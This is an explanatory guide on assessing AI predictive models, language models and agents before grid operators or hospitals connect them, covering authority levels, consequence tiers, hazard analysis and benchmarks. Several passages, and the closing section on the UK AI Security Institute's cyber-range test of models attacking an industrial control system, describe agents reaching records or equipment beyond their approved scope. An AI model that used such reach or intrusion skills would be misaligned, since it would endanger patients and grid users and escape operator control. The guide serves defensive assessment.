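# Assessing an AI system before connecting it to a power grid or a hospital network

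## What does it mean to connect an AI system to a grid or a hospital network?

Electricity grids and hospitals both depend on computer networks, which monitor the flow of power through lines and transformers in a grid and the condition and treatment of patients in a hospital. Their operators, meaning the grid company or the hospital, have used statistical forecasts for decades. They are now adding AI systems that learn from data, write text and in some cases carry out tasks through other software. Before linking such a system to its network, an operator has to find out what the system can do, how it fails, and what it could reach or change once connected. This work is called a pre-connection assessment.

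Connecting an AI system means giving it a standing channel to the network's own systems, whether it only reads data or also sends something back. A hospital that lets a program read every new blood result has connected it, even if the program cannot change the results, because staff will act on what it shows them. A nurse who types a question into a public chatbot does not create such a channel, though she may leak data.

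### Inside a grid control room

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The equipment that keeps them matched includes sensors in substations, which measure voltage and current, and large switches called breakers, which can cut off a line. Controllers beside them collect the readings and pass on commands. Some of these controllers, called protective relays, open a breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, without waiting for a command from the control room.

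Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from the substations every few seconds, displays them on the control-room screens and sends commands back to the substations. The energy management system, a suite of programs that runs above SCADA, estimates the state of the whole network from imperfect measurements, tests what would happen if any one line or power station dropped out, and calculates how much each generator should produce. Dispatchers in the control room read the output of both systems and give the orders that the automation does not.

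Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from ordinary office computing. They often sort OT with the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process up to the corporate office. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies used the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* to map where AI already works or could work. The table below condenses that map.

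| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones, or for spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
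| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (stores of past readings), manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support staff decisions |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

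According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the operator has exported from the lower levels. The agencies' table does not list the energy management system, but it seems to belong at level 3.

A program's level identifies where it runs, but the program may be able to affect equipment at other levels. For example, a program on a level 4 office server with a working SCADA login can effectively open a breaker at level 0. Network separation is meant to close such paths.

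### Inside a hospital network

The centre of a hospital network is the electronic health record, which holds notes, results, diagnoses and orders. According to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, over 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had a certified record by 2024, while fewer than 10% had fully electronic systems in 2008. Hospitals also use more specialised systems. The laboratory system takes in test orders, tracks samples and returns results. The pharmacy system checks prescriptions and releases drugs, often through a locked dispensing cabinet on the ward, and the imaging archive stores X-rays and scans. At the bedside, monitors send out heart rate and blood pressure readings, and pumps and ventilators act on the patient's body. Integration software carries messages between all of these systems and translates their formats.

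An assessment should treat the patient record as a system that can trigger treatment, as well as a store of information. When a doctor signs an antibiotic order in the record, the order goes to the pharmacy system, a pharmacist checks it, the dispensing cabinet releases the drug and a nurse gives the dose. An AI system that can place orders in the record can therefore start a process that ends with a drug entering a patient's vein. Hospitals also run operational technology (OT) in the ordinary sense, since the definition that CISA takes from the US standards institute NIST includes building management systems. The Purdue levels fit the clinical side only loosely, because a nurse at the bedside may set by hand the same pump that takes its programme from the record.

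In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI integrated into their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology policy office. Fewer used generative AI, the family that includes language models. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% used it. Another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, so the share in 2026 is probably a good deal higher.

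### What kind of AI, and how much authority

A predictive model learns from data to forecast, classify or raise alerts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools. The Texas grid operator uses one to forecast the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other to detect anomalies in market prices. In hospitals, a sepsis score estimates a patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models return a number or a label, which an assessor can compare with what later happened.

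A language model produces text or code in response to text and other input, and its answers are harder to grade. CISA points out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. Two differently worded answers may also both be right. In August 2025, ERCOT listed further weaknesses for grid work, including scarce training data from the field and poor adaptation to physical principles. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test this.

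An agent is a language model or other AI system that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. It might query a database, run a simulation, read the result and then send a command. An assessor has to examine its actions as well as its text, including intermediate actions that don't appear in the final answer. Many products combine different kinds of AI system, such as an agent that calls a predictive model as one of its tools.

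None of this determines how much power the operator hands over. That is a separate choice, the authority level, and it has four settings:

- **Read only:** the AI reads data and displays what it finds, such as a forecast or a summary of alarms.
- **Recommend:** it proposes a specific action, and a person who agrees carries it out in another program.
- **Act after approval:** it prepares the action and executes it once a person says yes.
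- **Act alone:** it executes the action without waiting, while people supervise.

The step from "recommend" to "act after approval" is arguably the largest of them, though it looks small on a screen. An AI that can only recommend cannot send commands, so its mistakes affect the equipment only if a person acts on them. Once it can act after approval, it has a channel to the equipment, and a single click lets a command through. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describes an agent that asks for a yes or no before it re-runs a study or changes the output of generators.

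AI systems are already deployed at different levels of connection. At the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, a language-model tool checks requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, presented it as a pilot whose suggestions would remain advisory. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it is now in production, processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and leaves the final decision to human reviewers. Khuhro is an executive of the company that sells the tool, so the performance figures deserve some caution.

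Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, lets its Optimizer "act alone". The system predicts the imbalance between generation and consumption, chooses the cheapest offers of control energy (reserve power that corrects the imbalance) and activates them automatically. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, dates its move into productive operation to between January and May 2025. It had started as a decision-support tool that the control room hardly used. Steiner writes for the company and gives no error rates, so the account is good evidence that a grid operator has taken this step but weak evidence of how well the Optimizer works. A tool's authority can grow after it is introduced, as it did here, and an assessment of the advisory version would not have covered the automatic one.

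### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make the rest of the subject easier to follow. Neither the organisations nor the systems exist.

**Case A** is a control-room assistant at a transmission company, an agent built on a language model. It proposes shifting generation from one power station to another to relieve overloaded lines. Suppose a line with a limit of 400 megawatts is carrying 430. Power divides among the available paths according to physics, so each station affects the line by a different amount. In this example, cutting station X's output by one megawatt lowers the flow on the line by 0.5 megawatts, and raising station Y's output by one megawatt lowers it by another 0.1. Each megawatt moved from X to Y therefore lowers the flow by 0.6 megawatts, so the company needs to move 30 / 0.6 = 50 megawatts to bring the line back to its limit.

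Besides doing the arithmetic, which is the easy part, the assistant must check that the shift overloads no other line, that both stations can make the change, and that the grid would still survive the loss of any one component afterwards. It runs these checks using the company's conventional simulation software. At first the assistant only recommends shifts, and a dispatcher enters them. The company would like the assistant to carry out the shifts itself later.

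The task, known in the industry as congestion management, is realistic. Marot, Bessa and colleagues (2024) chose it as one of five control-room uses to study in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* because of its maturity and the sector's interest in it. The method also resembles a real design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described by Khuhro, in which agents look for overloads, check generator settings, call conventional solvers and re-run the study on the action they recommend.

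**Case B** is a hospital agent on the adult wards. It reads the health record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes, and flags patients who may have sepsis. It also drafts orders for those patients, typically for blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics, and a doctor signs or rejects each order. The agent combines a predictive model, which produces a risk score, with a language model, which reads the notes and writes the drafts.

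In Case B, the agent has different levels of authority for flags and draft orders. When it raises a flag, it recommends examining the patient. When it drafts an order, a single signature sends its text to the pharmacy, so it acts after approval, whatever the hospital's paperwork calls this arrangement.

### Scope, capability and reach

The question "What will this system do?" covers three separate things. **Scope** is the set of tasks the operator approves the system to do and the conditions under which it may do them. **Capability** is what the system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not the operator wants it to. **Reach** is every system and record the AI can read or change, directly or through something else it can use.

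Operators can easily leave the conditions out of the scope. An operator might approve a demand forecast for normal winters and then keep using it through a cold spell like the one in Texas in February 2021. Kroposki puts peak demand during that cold spell at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. The forecast would have been working outside its scope even though its task had not changed.

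In Case B, the agent's scope, capability and reach can differ widely. Its scope is limited to flagging sepsis and drafting orders for it on adult wards. Its capability is much wider, because a general language model can also summarise a psychiatric history, calculate a child's dose or write a database query, even though the hospital didn't ask for those skills. If the IT department gives the agent an ordinary clinician's login because that is the quickest way to get it running, its reach includes the record of every patient that login can open, including children. Its reach also extends to the pharmacy system and the dispensing cabinet, although the agent never interacts with either directly.

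An agent's approved scope, its access and its capability can each change without changing the other two. If the hospital issues a memo that confines the agent to two wards, the agent's login still opens the same records. Restricting the login to those wards would reduce the agent's access but not its capability. If the vendor upgrades the model, the agent may become more capable overnight while its approved scope stays the same. An operator that tests only the approved tasks will therefore learn little about the harm the agent could do outside them.

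### What the assessment delivers

The assessment ends in a decision to connect the system, connect it with limits, or refuse. The decision comes with the evidence behind it and the conditions under which it holds. The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequence tier, which groups uses by their worst credible harm. The decision applies only to a specific version of the system with specific tools, logins and level of authority, so an operator cannot use a general finding that the model is safe.

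An operator can refuse to connect an AI system without judging it dangerous. CISA advises operators to consider first whether an established capability already meets the need. This is a serious obstacle for Case A because conventional optimisation software can also calculate how to shift generation. The company would have to show what the assistant adds.

CISA also includes a short fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It lists the people affected, the data the system needs, requirements (data transfers may not take more than 80% of network bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare) and measures of success, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Setting such thresholds in advance is sound practice because it makes a disappointing result harder to excuse later. But the only risk listed is that staff might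 replace equipment too early. The assessment omits the risk that the model misses a failure, which is surely worse for a generator. The example works as a business case, but to justify connecting the system, it would also need to explain how the system fails and what it can reach.

In Case A, the company might decide to connect the assistant with limits. It would connect the assistant at the "recommend" level, for overloads on the lines the company has tested, with an account that can only read the energy management system. Dispatchers would stop using the assistant when the grid is in a state that the tests did not cover. The approval would lapse if the vendor changed the model, and the company would carry out a new assessment before giving the assistant any way to send commands to a power station.

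## How much harm could it do, and how thorough must the assessment be?

An operator cannot test everything about an AI system, so it must decide how much evidence is enough. It can start from the worst credible harm, meaning the worst outcome a plausible chain of events could produce, given what the system can reach and how much authority it has. This harm determines the consequence tier for that use of the system.

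Starting from harm makes sense because operators know more about it than about likelihood. A grid company can work out what happens if a particular line trips at peak demand, but it has no long failure record for a language model in a control room. Engineers usually estimate the risk of a power system by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network does not divide into parts like these, and that a new release can change how it behaves. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is no history to support a precise figure. Their framework is meant for risks to society from general-purpose AI, but a grid company could use this part of it.

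In Case A, the worst credible harm is probably a cascading outage. The control-room assistant recommends a shift in generation that relieves one line but overloads another, and a dispatcher enters it. The second line trips, its power moves onto neighbouring lines, and some of those trip too. The simulation software might reveal the second overload before this happens, or the dispatcher might spot it. The company has to show that the assistant runs the simulation every time and reports the result correctly, and that busy dispatchers catch bad advice. If the company can't show that a safeguard works, it shouldn't count on that safeguard when choosing the tier.

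### Four consequence levels for the grid

The most detailed scheme for electricity companies comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, take a utility through five steps:

1. **Identify the business context.** The utility rates its current processes from 1 to 5 and describes a specific problem, such as outage scheduling that takes six hours when the target is two.
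2. **Choose a use case.** A catalogue lists possible AI uses, each with a consequence level and a rating of how mature the technology is.
3. **Check readiness.** The utility examines its risk management, data and infrastructure, funding, staff, compliance and objectives.
4. **Plan the implementation.** It writes down what the system will and won't do, and decides whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
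5. **Choose safeguards.** These include manual override, monitoring and rules about who may approve changes.

Step 2 of Idaho National Laboratory's online *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* covers the risk inherent in the use, and step 3 covers the risk from the utility's own weaknesses. A forecasting tool might therefore be a modest risk in general but a poor choice for a company with unreliable data. A utility that only wants a first view of the risk can stop after the risk-management part of step 3.

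The table below condenses the catalogue's four levels.

| Level | What a failure could cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lost efficiency, delays to non-critical work | Predictive maintenance, equipment health monitoring, mobile tools for field crews |
| Moderate | Financial loss, worse reliability figures, slower response | Load and weather forecasts, market bidding, detection of cyber threats |
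| High | Extended outages, unsafe conditions, damaged equipment | Fault location, wildfire detection, power-flow studies |
| Highest | Cascading outages, immediate danger to people | Automatic changes to protection settings, fully autonomous control, language-model advice to control-room staff during complex events |

These ratings depend on what else the utility does. Jones and colleagues rate predictive maintenance as low because routine inspections continue and engineers review the predictions. But one purpose of the tool is to find maintenance the utility can defer. If managers cut the inspections because the model seems to work well, they remove the reason for the low rating.

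The catalogue's rating of language-model advice is harder to defend. It lists such advice in the same entry as fully autonomous control, which is rated on the grounds that the system acts without human approval. An assistant that only advises a dispatcher, as in Case A, fits the high level better, because that level allows some time for review. The company would still be wise to plan for the highest level and move down only if its evidence supports doing so.

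The workbook also includes a scoring form, which needs to be used with more care. The utility scores each use from 0 to 5 in nine categories, including loss of service, safety, equipment damage, privacy and reputation, and adds up the scores. A total of 15 or less means low risk, 16 to 30 medium, and 31 or more high. Only medium and high totals require the deeper analysis of how the system could fail.

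Adding the scores can hide a single catastrophic risk. A phone app that tells repair crews whether a line is dead could kill someone with a wrong answer, so it would score 5 for safety. It might also score 5 for reputation, 3 for cost, 1 for equipment damage and 0 for everything else. The total of 14 counts as low risk, so the utility could skip the deeper analysis. It would be better to set the tier by the worst score for safety or loss of service, and use the total only to compare projects.

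Jones and colleagues ask for more rigorous safeguards at higher levels but leave the details to the utility. On one reasonable scale, the vendor's results and a check against the utility's own past data may be enough for a low-level use. A moderate use would also need a shadow trial, in which staff record the AI's outputs on live data without using them. At the high level, the utility would add a structured search for hazards, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and reviewers from outside the project. A use at the highest level would also need independent protection that the utility has tested separately, including a non-AI fallback and a safety filter that blocks commands outside fixed limits.

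### Two scales for medical software

Hospitals can draw on an older scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) combines two scales. The first is the patient's situation:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.
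- **Serious:** accurate diagnosis or treatment is still very important, but there is normally time to notice a wrong recommendation.
- **Non-serious:** the condition usually changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.

The second scale measures how much the software's output influences care. The output may **treat or diagnose**, leading to immediate or near-term action. It may **drive** care by guiding the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of disease. Or it may only **inform** staff, without triggering any action soon. According to *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, a summary by the US regulator, the FDA, combinations of the two scales fall into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

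In Case B, sepsis is a critical condition. The agent's flags drive care because they identify patients whom a doctor should examine. The draft orders are harder to classify. "Treat" seems the more accurate description, because a single signature sends an order to the pharmacy, though the hospital could say that the drafts only aid treatment, which would also count as driving care. Classified as "treat", the draft orders are at the top of both scales and therefore in category IV. The flags are one step lower on the second scale.

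The IMDRF scheme bases its category on the manufacturer's intended use, so a hospital can't tell from the category whether its IT department has given the agent access to children's records. The scheme also excludes software that drives a hardware device, such as an infusion pump. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the scheme, covers a wider range of software and treats the degree of autonomy as a source of risk. It also treats two identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. A sepsis model for specialist nurses in intensive care would therefore need a separate assessment before a general ward used it.

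Neither document creates a legal classification. A hospital or grid company has to check separately whether its system falls into a legal class, such as the high-risk class in the EU's AI Act.

### Why the same model can move to another tier

A model's tier can change even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, Jones and colleagues rate forecasting electricity demand as moderate because staff have several chances to correct a forecast between the day ahead and the hour of use. If a program automatically buys reserve power based on the forecast, most of those chances disappear, and the same errors lead directly to action. An operator should therefore rate each authority level separately, even if the vendor sells them as settings of one product.

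Speed matters because people need time to notice a mistake and respond. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. Human supervision offers little protection if the system acts within milliseconds. A slower system can also cause harm before its supervisors respond if it repeats a small error hundreds of times.

Some mistakes are also much easier to reverse than others. Jones and colleagues note that a company can correct a bad market bid in a later trading interval. A utility can quickly close a breaker again but may wait many months for a new transformer. A nurse can stop an infusion but cannot take back the drug already in the patient's blood. The reversal must also come in time. In Case A, a dispatcher can easily undo a shift of 50 megawatts, but this helps only if it happens before the second line trips.

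The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the power industry, is still preparing a common scheme for utilities that takes account of such factors. Its *SAFERai.power* project aims to produce a risk framework with use-case tiers, evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. The framework will cover advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and "exceptional autonomous use". Safeguards are to become stronger as the possible consequences, the system's access and its power to change things increase. EPRI also plans to collect evidence from vendors and utilities separately, because a utility can deploy a sound product in an unsafe way.

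According to the American Public Power Association, the project has more than 25 founding members. They include the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, and the grid operators PJM and MISO. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, so companies that sell AI technology are helping to write the framework for assessing it. Their technical knowledge is useful, but utilities should probably want an outside review of the framework. EPRI expects to publish version 1.0 between 13 and 18 months into the project and the full toolkit in 2028. Until then, a utility could start from the level in the Cognito catalogue and adjust it for authority, speed and reversibility.

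### Finding the commands that could cause harm

The tier determines how thorough the assessment must be, but the operator still has to find the situations that could lead to harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which makes it useful for AI systems because they can give dangerous commands even when no component has broken.

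The analysis has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a blackout or a patient's death, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram showing the people and programs that give commands, the equipment or staff that carry them out, and the feedback that returns. Next, the analyst identifies how each command could be unsafe, and finally looks for possible causes, such as old sensor readings or a confusing display.

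A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows each way for one command from each invented case. In Case A, the line is carrying 430 megawatts, above its limit of 400.

| Unsafe control action | Case A: move 50 megawatts from station X to station Y | Case B: give an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The line stays at 430 megawatts, overheats and may trip | A patient with sepsis goes untreated |
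| Given wrongly | The command swaps the two stations, and the flow rises to 460 megawatts | The patient is allergic to the drug |
| Mistimed | X cuts its output before Y responds, so the line still carries 405 megawatts and the grid is 50 megawatts short | The order comes hours late, or the dose comes before the blood cultures and makes them less reliable |
| Wrong duration | The change stops after 30 megawatts, and the line still carries 412 | Treatment ends too early, or continues after tests have ruled out infection |

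The company turns each entry into a requirement and then a test. For the mistimed shift in Case A, it might require the two stations to change output together. It could then simulate a failure at station Y and check whether the assistant warns the dispatcher or keeps recommending the cut at X. The tier determines how much of this testing the company needs.

The first row is easy to overlook because a team that grades only the assistant's recommendations will never see the ones it failed to make. In Case B, the hospital has to examine the records of patients the agent did not flag to find out how many cases of sepsis the agent missed.

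STPA does not estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, and its results depend on the analyst's diagram. If the diagram leaves out the path from the agent's login to the pharmacy system, the analysis will miss every command that could be sent along it. A general-purpose agent may also be able to issue too many different commands for anyone to examine them all. It makes sense to start with those that can affect equipment or patients.

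### Which uses should an operator rule out?

It may be right to refuse some uses without further testing. CISA and its partner agencies hold that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. Their guidance is voluntary, and guidance specific to AI agents followed in May 2026.

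It is not obvious what counts as making a safety decision. A language model that opens a breaker to protect a line is clearly making one. On a narrow reading, the assistant in Case A is not, because the dispatcher decides. But CISA is also concerned about false information reaching the people who decide. If a dispatcher has two minutes to act and no time to check the advice, the assistant has in effect made the decision. The company should therefore find out how much time dispatchers have in practice to check the advice, whoever is formally responsible.

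Others leave more room for autonomy. Jones and colleagues describe fully autonomous control as a future use that would need extensive validation and fail-safe design, and EPRI allows for it in exceptional cases. The disagreement is partly about whether an operator could ever collect enough evidence to justify it. Better models may weaken the objection that AI is unreliable, but they would not necessarily resolve CISA's other concerns, such as the difficulty of auditing AI decisions and meeting safety certification standards. The case for ruling out language models seems strong for fault protection, where they would add risk for little benefit because protective relays already respond in a fraction of a second.

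The business-case test in the guidance follows the same reasoning. Before choosing AI, the operator compares it with other technologies on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety. CISA also asks whether the organisation can maintain the system and protect the hardware and software it adds. In Case A, the company should compare dispatchers who use the assistant with dispatchers who use conventional optimisation software alone. In Case B, the obvious alternative is an early-warning score that nurses calculate from vital signs. The score doesn't use clinical notes, but it is cheap and easy to check, and it can't be used to order drugs.

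The assessment should compare the AI system with present practice, which also fails. Doctors sometimes recognise sepsis late, and dispatchers sometimes miss a better way to relieve a line. Jones and colleagues include questions about what problems exist without the AI and whether they are likely to get worse, but these questions are optional. That seems a mistake, because an assessment that records only the harm AI could cause will favour delay even when delay is more dangerous.

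Suppose the hospital in Case B treats 400 patients with sepsis a year and starts treatment late for 80 of them. If the agent could prevent half of these delays, it would help 40 patients a year, so another six months of testing would mean 20 more late treatments. The hospital should weigh this serious harm against what the extra tests are likely to reveal.

The weakness in this argument is that it assumes the benefit. The hospital won't know whether the agent will halve late treatment until it has tested the agent, whose mistakes could cancel out part of the gain. Jones and colleagues cite data from several industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure measures business value, not patient safety, but it suggests that operators shouldn't take a vendor's promised benefits for granted.

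The hospital can reduce the harm from delay by deciding on the flags and the draft orders separately. If the flags pass their tests first, it can connect only those, and doctors will keep writing the orders themselves. Patients would still get much of the possible benefit, since the main problem is late recognition. Meanwhile, the hospital can collect the stronger evidence it needs before the agent can send an order to the pharmacy.

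## What can the system do, inside and outside its intended task?

An operator needs to measure how well an AI system does its approved task, such as relieving an overloaded line or drafting orders for a patient with sepsis, and to know what else the system could do with the same access. An assessor should test the approved task with the system set up exactly as staff will use it, since extra help would inflate the result. When testing for unwanted capabilities, it makes more sense to give the system every advantage, because a weak test could miss a skill that turns up later.

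### Questions about power systems

The easiest way to test a language model is to give it an exam. EPRI, the research organisation behind the SAFERai.power project, has written one for the electricity industry. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, it contains more than 2,100 questions and answers from 94 experts.

EPRI (2026) ran the test in three phases. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then answered them again with web search. In the third phase, they wrote short answers to a subset of the questions with the options removed. The table gives results from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Each figure is the median of three runs, and a hard question counts three times as much as an easy one.

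| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with web search | Short answers, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

With web search, all four models get the same multiple-choice score. When they have to write their own answers, their scores fall by 21 to 36 points and end up as much as 15 points apart. A utility that chose among them on multiple-choice scores could not have seen this difference. On expert-level questions, EPRI reports that the top models scored only about 46 to 71%.

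Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If every question has four options, a model that knows 81% of the answers and guesses the others will score about 86%, only five points higher. The rest of the drop probably occurs because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, though stricter grading may also contribute.

These models date from 2025, and current ones may well score higher. But as of July 2026, EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* still described strong results on standard questions and weaker ones on expert-level tasks.

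The bigger limitation is that control-room work doesn't consist of answering questions. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets somewhat closer to that work with 1,371 questions, most of them about dispatch, monitoring the grid and restarting it after a total blackout. It grades factual accuracy and qualities such as stability and security. But its questions are true/false, multiple choice or short answer, so the assistant in Case A could do well on all of them and still enter the wrong station in the simulation software.

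Based on the scores, EPRI Journal recommends that utilities start with uses where errors are easy to detect and do little damage, and have engineers review anything that affects safety or reliability. EPRI plans pilots with utilities to measure how AI assistants perform in real workflows. Until those results exist, a good exam score is a reason to keep testing a model, but testing may not be worth continuing after a poor one.

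### Running a simulated grid

Unlike an exam, a simulation can test whether a series of actions keeps the grid running. The best-known example is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the 2020 contest in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*.

Each competing program controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps for up to a week, or 2,016 decisions. At each step it could reconnect a line, change how lines were connected inside a substation, or shift generation between power stations. A line that stayed overloaded for too long tripped, which could start a cascade. A blackout ended the run. In one track, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines without warning. The organisers scored each program on the cost of running the grid, with a heavy penalty for a blackout.

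This design penalises short-sighted decisions. A program might relieve one line at noon in a way that leaves the grid unable to cope with the evening peak, and a test of the noon decision alone would count it as correct. A 2021 edition also gave programs credit for warning a human operator before they ran into trouble, but limited the number of warnings. This feature seems especially useful for an assessment.

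The competition scores are old and of little use for assessing Case A, because most of the successful programs were not language models. They relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in the simulator. But the company can copy the competition's testing method. It could load several hundred past overloads into its own simulator, let the assistant recommend a shift for each, apply the recommendation and run the simulation forward for a day.

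Even then, the simulation would leave out a good deal. Its five-minute steps skip everything that happens within seconds, such as a voltage swing after a power station trips. The programs also acted alone in the competitions, so the results don't show whether a tired dispatcher would notice a bad recommendation. AI4REALNET, a European research project that started in 2023, addresses the second problem. It uses the same grid simulator, along with simulators for railways and air traffic, to study AI that advises people, AI that learns alongside them, and AI that acts alone, since each arrangement needs its own results.

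### Working in a simulated health record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a comparable test for agents in hospitals. It uses a simulated health record with 100 patient profiles and more than 700,000 pieces of data. Physicians wrote 300 tasks for it. Some only require the agent to find information, such as a patient's latest blood result. Others require it to change the record, for example by ordering magnesium if a check shows that the patient's level is low.

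The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only retrieved information but 54% of those that required an action. AI companies have replaced that model several times since, so these numbers aren't a reliable guide to current agents. The gap between retrieving information and acting is the more useful finding. In Case B, the agent could flag sepsis accurately and still draft unsound orders.

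The tasks in *MedAgentBench* are also tidier than work on a ward. They have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, whereas two good doctors treating sepsis may disagree about whether to give antibiotics now or wait an hour for a result. The simulated patients don't deteriorate while the agent works, and no nurse corrects a wrongly entered temperature halfway through. The benchmark also doesn't check for unnecessary access to records, which matters for privacy. An agent that opened six records it had no reason to open would still get full marks if its result was correct.

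The hospital in Case B would therefore need its own test, which it could build from past admissions. The test should include patients with sepsis, patients who looked similar but had something else, patients with drug allergies and patients whose results were missing. Clinicians who had not seen the agent's drafts would decide in advance which orders were acceptable for each patient. The hospital would then count dangerous orders separately from incomplete ones, because a single combined score would rank an agent that orders penicillin once for an allergic patient above one that omits a blood culture in eight of 300 cases.

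### Why a good average is not enough

Agents work in steps, so small error rates compound. Suppose the assistant in Case A takes 20 steps to produce a recommendation, including reading the line flows, choosing two stations, setting up the simulation and interpreting its output. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, that chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish 99% of its tasks without an error, the assistant would need about 99.95% reliability at every step.

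Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent. An assistant that misreads a station's name at step 2 may get the next ten steps wrong too. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable, the success rate for the whole task could be as low as 80%, if every error falls in a different run, or as high as 99%, if the errors all fall in the same runs. An assessor can't work out the true rate by multiplying the scores of separate steps, and should count how many complete tasks the system gets right.

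Checks along the way can prevent many failures. If the assistant catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the failure rate at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate for 20 independent steps rises from 82% to 98%. This is a good reason to make the assistant rerun the simulation to check its own recommendation, and to test the checks themselves by planting an error at one step and seeing whether the assistant finds it.

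An average over complete tasks can still mislead if the failures cluster in the worst conditions. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 1,000 past overloads, 900 from ordinary days and 100 from storms. The assistant gets 99% of the ordinary cases right and 80% of the storm cases. It makes nine mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, so its overall score is 97%. Most of its mistakes happen when lines are out of service and dispatchers have the least time to check its advice. The company should set a separate pass mark for storms. It may also need to include more storm cases than would occur naturally, because 100 give only a rough estimate.

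Repeating each test also matters, because a language model's answers to the same case can vary. A hospital that runs each case once can't distinguish an agent that gets the same 90% of cases right every time from one that gets every case right nine times out of ten. The hospital may be able to identify the cases the first agent fails and exclude them from its scope, but the second agent could fail on any patient.

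### Skills that the job description leaves out

Skills outside the approved task are hardly a concern for a narrow predictive model, since a demand forecasting model can't write an email or break into a server. A language model is different because its developer trained it on an enormous range of text and code. When a vendor adds instructions and tools to turn it into a sepsis agent, the instructions change what it usually does but remove few of its other skills.

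Many of the skills that make an agent good at its job are also useful to an intruder in a computer network. To investigate a patient's results or an overloaded power line, for example, an agent has to search unfamiliar systems, work out how a tool behaves and try another approach when one fails. An operator that chooses a more capable agent for the approved task should therefore expect it to be more capable outside that task as well.

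The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a complete attack without harming anyone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of these, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no other model had completed it either.

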